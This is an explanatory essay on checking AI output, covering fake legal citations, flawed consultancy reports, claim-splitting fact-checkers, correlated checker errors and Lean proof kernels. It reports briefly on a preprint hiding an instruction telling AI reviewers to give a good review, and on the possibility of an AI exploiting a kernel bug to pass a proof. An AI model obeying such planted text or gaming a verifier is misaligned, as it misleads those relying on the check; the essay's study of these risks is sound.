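The participants in those experiments risked a few pence by skipping a check. Lawyers and consultants risk fees, fines and their reputations, yet some have passed on false AI output without looking up the sources. These cases are on record because something went wrong, and correct AI answers rarely lead to judgments or news stories, so the cases can't show how often relying on a provider's reputation fails.

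### Lawyers and invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury on a flight. One of his lawyers researched the law with ChatGPT, then a few months old, and the resulting brief cited several court decisions that did not exist. The lawyer later told the judge he hadn't thought ChatGPT could make up cases. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes.

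Avianca's lawyers searched for the decisions, couldn't find them and told the court. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two of the passenger's lawyers, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of similar court decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). With a few exceptions, the database includes a decision only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed.

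Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth, with more than five weeks of that quarter left. About 60% of his collection dates from this year, but the numbers are falling, and he gives most of the credit to better models and tools. He doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem, saying "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". Courts decide millions of cases a year, so he may well be right, but the database can't confirm this because it omits errors that courts missed and filings in which AI worked well.

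Hicks reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. The tenant could become one of them if she repeated claim 4 in court.

Other counts use different criteria. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI system had invented. In another, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would win the highest possible sentence. The officer's request was a serious misuse of AI, but nobody in that case believed a false answer. The 100 cases in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), kept by a barrister, include suspected ones.

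People at respected institutions make these mistakes too. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search, according to the extracts in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Search engines can show AI answers to people who never chose to consult an AI system, and who may be relying on the reputation of a search engine they have used for years.

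Large firms have made the same mistake. Delaware's Court of Chancery fined a lawyer at Richards Layton & Finger, one of the state's leading firms, for failing to verify a brief that contained AI-generated errors. The court did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. In May 2026 the international firm Pinsent Masons reported itself to the solicitors' regulator after a similar failure, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026).

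Such fines are small for a big firm, but false citations also harm other people. Opposing lawyers spend hours looking for cases that don't exist. One New York judge ended a case as a sanction, which can hurt the client as much as the lawyer. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opponents who had uncovered the false citations.

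Confirming that a cited case exists doesn't show that the claim about it is true. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer's staff had prepared a brief with CoCounsel, an AI tool sold by the legal database Westlaw. The cases in the brief were real, but some quotations were false and some arguments misleading, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). A federal appeals court held that the lawyer should not have left the checking to staff.

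Correcting only the obvious error can leave a false claim in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had revised the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations. They filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

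### Research tools from trusted publishers

A lawyer who distrusts ChatGPT may still trust CoCounsel because it comes from Thomson Reuters. Lawyers have relied for decades on that company's research service, Westlaw, and on its rival LexisNexis. Both companies now sell AI tools that write answers from documents retrieved from their own databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero" in Westlaw's tool.

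In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues report a 2024 test of those promises. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan in advance so they couldn't adjust it to fit the results, and marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, and as incomplete if the system refused to answer, missed the question or gave no citations.

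Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. The publishers' tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 but fell far short of what their makers had advertised. Excluding incomplete answers, about one in five answers from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination, as did more than two in five from Westlaw's tool.

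In one test, testers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It gave *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge had decided. The citation was genuine, so the advertised promise about citations arguably held, but the answer was wrong. After releasing a new version, LexisNexis said that it was promising "not perfection", but that every linked citation would be free of hallucination. A lawyer could easily take that as a promise about the whole answer.

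Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed a lower hallucination rate than the researchers had found, but it did not publish the results. It fairly complained that the first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. The researchers then gained access to that tool and found that it hallucinated more often than the others. Some of the marking required judgement, since a second assessment matched the original labels 85.4% of the time.

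These percentages no longer fairly describe either company's products. LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel that August. *Farris* shows that a recent tool can still help produce a false quotation, but one brief can't show whether such errors have become rarer.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026) is a more recent but narrower test of tools that both companies sell for comparing the laws of all fifty American states. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state had a particular rule on unemployment insurance, and checked the answers against a table that government lawyers had compiled. Lexis+ AI was right 64% of the time and Westlaw's tool 58%.

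Westlaw's tool found 91% of the rules in the government's table, but half of the rules it reported were not in it. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the table's rules. A lawyer who trusted Westlaw's tool would tell clients about rules that don't exist, while one who trusted Lexis+ AI would miss most of the real ones. The comparison was a little unfair to Westlaw because its tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it.

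In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender describes asking AI assistants whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The assistants give a plausible answer and cite a case, but the case does not match their description of it.

### A consultancy's name on the report

Readers of a consultancy's report often don't know that AI helped write it. They rely on the firm, whose staff rely on the AI system, knowingly or not.

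In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte on a A$439,000 contract to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she hadn't written. It also cited a journal article by Carolyn Adams that doesn't seem to exist, and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney.

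Christopher Rudge, a welfare academic, spotted the errors. On 22 August a journalist raised them with DEWR, according to emails the department released under freedom of information law. By then, Crawford had confirmed that the books were not hers.

In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said its staff had given AI tools, including ChatGPT, their complete list of sources and draft citations to complete and format. The tools introduced errors into the list that the staff already had. Staff reviewed the output without looking up each finished citation, and they corrected some mistakes but missed others.

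Deloitte wrote that it had told DEWR "the nature and cause of the errors". DEWR's deputy secretary replied that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never mentioned AI as the cause. She asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the contract. DEWR later confirmed that Deloitte would repay it, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025).

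Deloitte's corrected version fixed the references and an inaccurate summary of a court case, and the firm said its findings and recommendations had not changed. That is plausible, because the review was mainly about computer code. But it also means some of the footnotes did not support the conclusions as a reader would have assumed.

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG had a similar problem with a report on customer service and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which it published in October 2025 and withdrew in June 2026. In between, trade publications and a Czech newspaper repeated the report's claims. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* (2026), the bank UBS, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service told the Financial Times that they disputed what the report said about their use of AI. KPMG said it was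 investigating, and that it expected staff to "validate content and verify independent sources".

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and fake citations, had prompted the story. Its staff judged that only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 pointed to real sources but got titles, authors or dates wrong, and 12 were too vague to trace. For the 33 sources they could identify, they also judged whether the source supported the claim attached to it. Counting up the two lists of verdicts in GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* gives this result:

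| Verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Doubtful (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

A citation's accuracy gave little indication of whether its source supported the claim. The report's claim about UBS correctly cited a real magazine article, but the article did not describe AI agents. UBS called the claim "factually incorrect", as Moon (2026) notes in *A report on the benefits of AI*. Six citations that GPTZero classed as hallucinated led to sources that did support the claims. Someone checking only that each reference existed would have passed the UBS claim and rejected several sound ones.

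GPTZero has an interest in finding fake citations, and its evidence that AI wrote the report is indirect. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI involvement is unconfirmed. The false claims are better established, because the organisations they describe have disputed them.

The report's errors also spread back to AI systems. GPTZero shows ChatGPT and Gemini citing the report in their answers. A user who saw both answers would seem to have two assistants and a famous consultancy agreeing independently, when all three statements came from one unreliable report.

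Other organisations had withdrawn similar work before KPMG did. The Next Web reports that the consultancy EY took down a report on loyalty schemes in May 2026, and that South Africa's government had withdrawn its national AI policy after at least six of its 67 academic citations turned out to be invented.

### Who found the errors

People found most of these errors by looking for the cited item or reading it. Avianca's lawyers looked for the precedents, and GPTZero's staff traced the references. The lawyer in *Mata* asked another question of the system that had made the mistake, which did not help. UBS and the other organisations are partial exceptions, because they knew the facts about themselves without opening a source.

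The people who checked usually had a reason to. A lawyer gains from discrediting the other side's brief, Rudge knew the academic field, and GPTZero had a product to sell. Litigants almost always face an opponent, whereas a consultancy's report may have no hostile reader. Seven weeks passed between the date of Deloitte's report and the journalist's enquiry, and more than seven months between KPMG's publication and GPTZero's. The tenant has nobody to check for her until her landlord's lawyer reads her defence.

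This pattern partly reflects how the cases were found. Invented citations are easy to expose and embarrassing enough to report. When a false statement has no citation, an opponent has nothing to look up, and a subtle misreading of a real case may go unnoticed. These two kinds of error probably make up a larger share of undetected errors than of detected ones.

### Good outcomes and false alarms

Successful uses of AI are rarely recorded. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students on summer placements at firms said they used AI at work. If nearly as many qualified lawyers use it, most of that use evidently causes no trouble that reaches a judge, though some of the answers may still be wrong. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, another public defender asked ChatGPT for a provision of Washington State's code. ChatGPT got it wrong the first time, but with supervision the lawyer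 still found the answer fairly quickly. Magesh and colleagues thought the publishers' tools could be valuable as a first step in research.

Checks can also raise false alarms. GPTZero says its software catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, but the software flags anything it can't verify online, so it has a higher rate of false positives. The company doesn't state that rate. An accurate citation of an old book or a judgment behind a paywall could fail such a check.

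In the test of unemployment law, Afane and colleagues also tried STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build, and it initially scored 83%. The government's table listed ten states with programmes that let unemployed people start a business while keeping their benefits. STARA found nine of them and reported five more, which the researchers at first counted as mistakes. When they read the statutes, they found that all five belonged in the table.

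After similar corrections to other questions, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. The researchers re-examined only STARA's apparent errors, so the scores for Westlaw and Lexis+ AI may also be somewhat too low. A team of federal lawyers had spent more than six months compiling the table, so anyone comparing an AI answer with it would have had good reason to trust the table.

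## How is a single claim checked, and how reliable is the check?

Software can now do much of the searching that exposed those errors, checking one claim at a time. The tenancy answer is short enough to work through the steps by hand.

### Splitting the answer into claims

*FActScore* (2023), by Sewon Min and colleagues, set a pattern that many later methods follow. It splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, because part of a sentence can be true and part false. The tenant's answer was already divided into claims, but assistants often write in paragraphs. If the assistant had merged claims 2 and 3 into "The notice period is usually four months if you have done nothing wrong, and it can be four weeks if you owe rent," a checker would have to separate the two rules before it could pass one and reject the other.

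Cutting the sentence at "and" leaves a claim that starts with "it". *CREDENCE* (2026) describes software that uses fixed rules to catch such claims. In its example, a sentence about Albert Einstein becomes two claims, one beginning with "He", and a repair step replaces the pronoun with Einstein's name.

Words such as "usually" are easier to lose when an answer is split into claims. Without "usually", claim 2 would be false, because a few grounds for eviction need only two months' notice. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) requires the splitting step to keep negations, quantities, dates and words expressing possibility. Conditions can also be lost. Cutting claim 3 at its comma would produce "You owe rent" and "The notice period can be four weeks", neither of which the assistant asserted. The method in *Distill and Align Decomposition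 for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore has a model work out how the parts of a sentence relate before it splits them.

Splitting a sentence into smaller claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example that California and New York banned plastic bags, which can be split into one claim about each state, but also into "California exists". Their own method, Microsoft's Claimify, splits sentences, but they chose not to judge methods by how small the claims are.

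Splitting can also make the final verdict worse. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compared checking claims whole with checking them in parts. On a dataset of social-media rumours, splitting raised accuracy by about five percentage points when each part came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, adding parts without evidence of their own lowered accuracy by about five points. Splitting suits the tenant's answer because GOV.UK has a separate passage for each rule.

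### Restoring context and setting some sentences aside

A claim can make sense on its own and still lack context needed to check it. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence saying that John Smith supported government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. A checker given only "John Smith supports government regulations" may find evidence that he opposes healthcare regulations and mark the claim false, even though the original sentence was accurate.

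They propose a practical test for missing context. A checker writes the fullest version of the claim, looks for evidence on both it and the original, and sees whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the missing detail was harmless. Claim 2 fails this test because it doesn't mention England or the date. A checker could find the rules for Scotland, or those from before May 2026, and reject a true claim.

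Claimify puts the context it infers in square brackets, because an inference is less reliable than the assistant's own words. Claim 2 might become "[In England, for an assured periodic tenancy,] the notice period is usually four months if the tenant has done nothing wrong." This version is true, but the check can't establish whether the tenant has that kind of tenancy.

Claimify sets aside sentences that contain nothing to check. If the assistant had added "Try not to worry, and talk to your landlord early", Claimify would remove that sentence before splitting anything. It also drops sentences whose meaning readers couldn't agree on, such as "They will update the policy next year" when nothing shows who "they" are. It drops the whole ambiguous sentence even if part of it is clear, so some factual content goes unchecked.

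People don't find this sorting easy either. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators mark which of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers contained a factual claim. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.44 in their first practice round and 0.72 on the final set.

### Finding evidence and judging support

FActScore checks facts against one chosen source, such as Wikipedia. "Long-form factuality in large language models" (2024), by Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced SAFE, which has a language model write Google searches for each fact and judge whether the results support it. On about 16,000 facts, SAFE agreed with human annotators 72% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76.

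The evidence for claim 4 is the GOV.UK overview for tenants. The checker in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* splits evidence into overlapping chunks and compares the claim with each. It then judges the claim again against the full text, using the earlier result only as a hint. A chunk containing only the 12-month rule might seem to support claim 4. If the limit for tenants in arrears were in a later chunk, the checker would consider the two together only when it read the full text.

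A verdict of true or false isn't always possible. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) uses AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that allows four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, and conflicting evidence. Claim 4 is refuted. A checker that found both the eviction guide and the guide to assured periodic tenancies might reasonably call the evidence on claim 2 conflicting.

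The same work also tests systems that see only the claim, without evidence. This is a useful control because a system that scores well this way must be judging from memory or from how false claims tend to be worded. Such a system would be unreliable for checking claims about recent changes, such as a rule that changed in May.

### Combining the verdicts

FActScore gives an answer the share of its facts that the source supports:

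supported facts ÷ all facts in the answer.

The tenant's answer scores 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* uses a stricter rule that flags the whole answer if even one claim is unsupported. That rule suits someone who will act on everything she reads, but it produces more false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 40% of error-free ten-claim answers.

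Links need their own measures. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang defined two in "Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" (2023), and researchers have since used them to audit commercial assistants:

citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims that need checking.

The tenant's answer has two links and five claims. Changing only the links gives very different scores.

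| Version of the answer | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| As given: links on claims 2 and 4, only the first supporting its claim | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |
| Without the link on claim 4 | 1 ÷ 1 = 100% | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |
| As given, plus correct links on claims 1, 3 and 5 | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |

The middle version has perfect precision, but it still contains the false claim and gives the tenant no page where they could discover the mistake. Neither precision nor recall measures whether a claim is true. Claim 3 is true but counts against recall because it has no link, while a false claim linked to an outdated page that supports it counts in favour of both.

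### How accurate are automatic checkers?

Most claims in a good assistant's answers are true, so a checker can score high on ordinary accuracy without catching any errors. If 95% of claims are true, a checker that passes every claim is right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. A checker that passes every claim has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

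*GauntletScore* (2026) describes the standard test, LLM-AggreFact, which averages balanced accuracy over eleven collections of claims that people have checked against documents and labelled. The top systems on its public ranking scored about 77% in early 2025, which is well short of reliable, although human labels contain mistakes too.

Harder claims lower the scores further. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) tested models on claims that a checker can settle only by combining several pieces of evidence. OpenAI's o3 was right 65% of the time, GPT-4o 51% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 35%. Their developers have since replaced all three, and current models should do better.

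Cheaper checkers are becoming common. In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which return a probability for a set question instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* cites a comparison in which such a model scored about 2.9 points below a leading general model in balanced accuracy, at about 1/64 of the price. One compromise is to send a claim to the expensive model only when the cheap one's confidence is low. Do Rosario and Atef tried this on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact and found that the savings depended on how many claims they sent on, not on using the cheap model's confidence to choose them. This suggests that its confidence was not a good guide to which claims needed a second check.

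### What an imperfect checker achieves

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims and 50 of them are false. A checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It catches 40 false claims and misses 10. It also flags 47.5 of the 950 true claims, on average, and passes 902.5.

The checker therefore passes 912.5 claims, of which 10 are false, so the error rate among passed claims falls from 5% to about 1.1%. It flags 87.5 claims, of which 40 (about 46%) are real errors. A user who sees a flag should look into the claim rather than assume it is false, because slightly more than half of flagged claims are true.

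This checker has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, well above the 2025 leaders. The next two checkers in the table both score 77.5% but behave very differently.

| Checker | False claims caught, out of 50 | True claims flagged, out of 950 | Share of flags that are real errors | Error rate among passed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 46% | 1.1% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 5% | 30 | 47.5 | 39% | 2.2% |
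| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 40% | 47.5 | 380 | 11% | 0.4% |

*GauntletScore* makes the same point about published results, where a single headline figure can hide how many unsupported claims a checker catches. The last checker in the table might suit a law firm that will read every flagged citation anyway, but most other people would soon ignore it.

The share of flags that are real also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If only 1% of its claims were false, the checker that catches 80% of errors would find 8 errors and raise 49.5 false alarms per 1,000 claims, so about 14% of its flags would be real. If 20% of the claims were false, 80% of the flags would be real. As assistants improve, a larger share of flags will therefore be false alarms, even if the checker is as good as before.

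### When the checker makes the same mistakes

This arithmetic assumes that the checker catches 80% of the assistant's errors. A checker built on the same model may do much worse, because whatever caused a mistake can also lead the checker to approve it.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged answers in a fresh conversation, without knowing which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the checking model had produced it. A checker that accepted 71% of the 50 false claims would leave an error rate of 3.6%, even if it never flagged a true one.

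Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much. The model made the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases. It helped more to replace "Is this answer right?" with a narrow question about a visible detail that would settle the matter. In a trial, this caught 24% of the wrongly accepted answers, but it also rejected 12% of the correct ones. For claim 4, the equivalent would be to ask whether the 12-month rule protects a tenant who owes rent, and then read the passage.

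The effect may be weaker in larger models or on written claims, but similar results have appeared elsewhere. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites work by Tsui in which 14 open models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when these came from outside. It also explains why adding checkers helps less than people expect. If a checker catches 80% of the 50 false claims, the 10 it misses are the kind it is bad at catching. A second checker that caught 80% of errors independently would miss only 2 of those 10, but one with the same blind spots might catch none of them, and a third would do no better.

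Checking a claim with a model from another company helps, though less than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them.

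Part of this agreement may come from faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both know the right answer will appear to make the same mistake, and this would happen most with accurate models. Whatever the explanation, Kim and colleagues found that when they used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, in some cases by a wide margin when they came from its own provider. A provider that grades its assistant with its own model may therefore publish an inflated track record.

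There is also evidence that adding a review by a different model catches more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But this wasn't significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Reviews by a small, cheap model from Google were no better than Claude's reviews of its own work. The study is small, and Song could not confirm that all the records of Claude's reviews were unedited.

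*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports clearer gains on reasoning problems, including competition mathematics. Having a model score its own solutions worked no better than taking a simple vote among them. Choosing the solution that several different models agreed on worked best on every test, but the gains stopped once the only errors left were ones the models shared.

Much of the danger comes from checkers that rely on memory. If the checker reads the GOV.UK page, its evidence is independent of the assistant even when its judgement is not. It could still misread the page as the assistant did, but it is less likely to repeat a rule that Parliament has abolished.

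### What checking claims can't catch

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the original method: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source never contradicts itself. None of the three fits the tenancy answer well. GOV.UK's guides appear to contradict each other on claim 2, and claim 4 could lead to the tenant losing her home, while the rest of the answer is mostly harmless.

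The source can also be wrong. A claim copied from the April version of the GOV.UK page would have passed a check against that version. Scientific papers can contain errors too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports an audit in which one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. A checker that doesn't look up a paper's references will miss the false ones, though a false reference doesn't make the paper's findings false.

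Sources may contain text meant to influence the checker. The same article describes a preprint with an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph, telling any AI reviewer to give a good review. Checkers that read web pages could encounter similar instructions.

Counting sources doesn't solve the problem if several copied the same report, as happened with KPMG's report. A checker that searches the web would have to trace where each page got its information to detect this, but it usually has only the pages themselves.

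Checking individual claims does not detect omissions. FActScore measures whether the stated facts are right, so a model can raise its score by stating fewer of them. If the assistant had given only claims 1, 2 and 5, all three would pass, but a tenant three months behind with her rent would expect four months' notice instead of four weeks. To catch this, a checker would need a list of what a good answer must contain, and somebody would have to write that list for every kind of question.

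### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematical statements together with their proofs. Its small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, regardless of the author's reputation. Nobody can check claim 4 this way, because evidence about tenancy law consists of texts that someone has to interpret.

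On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told the site he expected people to find more errors.

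About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project blog. This is weak evidence for Lean on its own, because the same mistake led to all three withdrawals, and a single mistake had a better than even chance of being in papers without code. A better argument for Lean is that its kernel would reject a proof with a step that depends on a wrong sign.

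The phrase "checked in Lean" can still promise too much. The Xena Project sets out four questions to ask about any such proof, especially one that an AI wrote, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists them as follows:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in the text?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean runs through it without an error?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms, the assumptions it takes for granted?
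4. Does a second kernel agree?

By November, people had not yet applied all four checks to many of OpenAI's papers, though the Xena Project saw no reason to think that any would fail.

Even compiling a proof can take more computing power than most people have at home. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. The Xena Project's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

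### Trusting the kernel

The kernel, like any program, can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted it. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that it got through because of two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Developers had already fixed nanoda's bug, and they fixed the kernel's within an hour of the report.

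The episode raised doubts about whether independent checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. He compared using one to towing a spare car that also fails to start. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda had caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson's objection, although the bugs came from a deliberate search, not from proofs anyone had relied on.

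Lean has since added four more kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a contradiction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes what must still be trusted. The proof assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent, and the original kernel checked the proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have faults, so con-leche's developers made a version in another programming language, since the same fault is unlikely to occur in both.

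An AI system might exploit a bug in the kernel when it can't find a real proof. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try this unless somebody asked it to. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

### Does the formal statement match the prose?

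The Xena Project gives an example of two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but state something false. They say that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because writing a false statement is not an error, though any attempted proof of it would fail.

A more worrying mistake turns a hard claim into an easy one, which can then be proved in Lean. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, did this on purpose with Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Karazoupis replaced "the sum equals the target" with a condition on what is left after subtracting, so the primes 3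 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the submitted statement was true.

OpenAI's release contains a milder version of the problem. According to the Xena Project, for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw Lean code beside a paper could easily assume that it did.

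An expert can compare a short formal statement with the prose claim in minutes, but some statements are very long. Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its formal statement means, and the Xena Project's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

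Even when the formal statement is correct, the written argument may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down, and argue that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. When an AI system translates a flawed argument into Lean, it can replace the flawed step with one that works. The theorem is still proved if its formal statement is right, but mathematicians who study the written version to learn why it holds may be reading an argument that nobody has checked.

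Small projects can have the same problem. The website Artificial Wasteland used the four questions to check the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

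## Do citations and claim-level provenance deliver what they promise?

Readers expect a link beside a claim to lead to a page that supports it. Researchers found that cited pages supported about nine in ten claims in one large test but little more than half in another. Even a page that supports the claim may have been written to mislead AI systems. Engineers have proposed stronger records of where a claim came from, and a few experiments have tested whether such records change what people believe or do.

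### How often the cited page supports the claim

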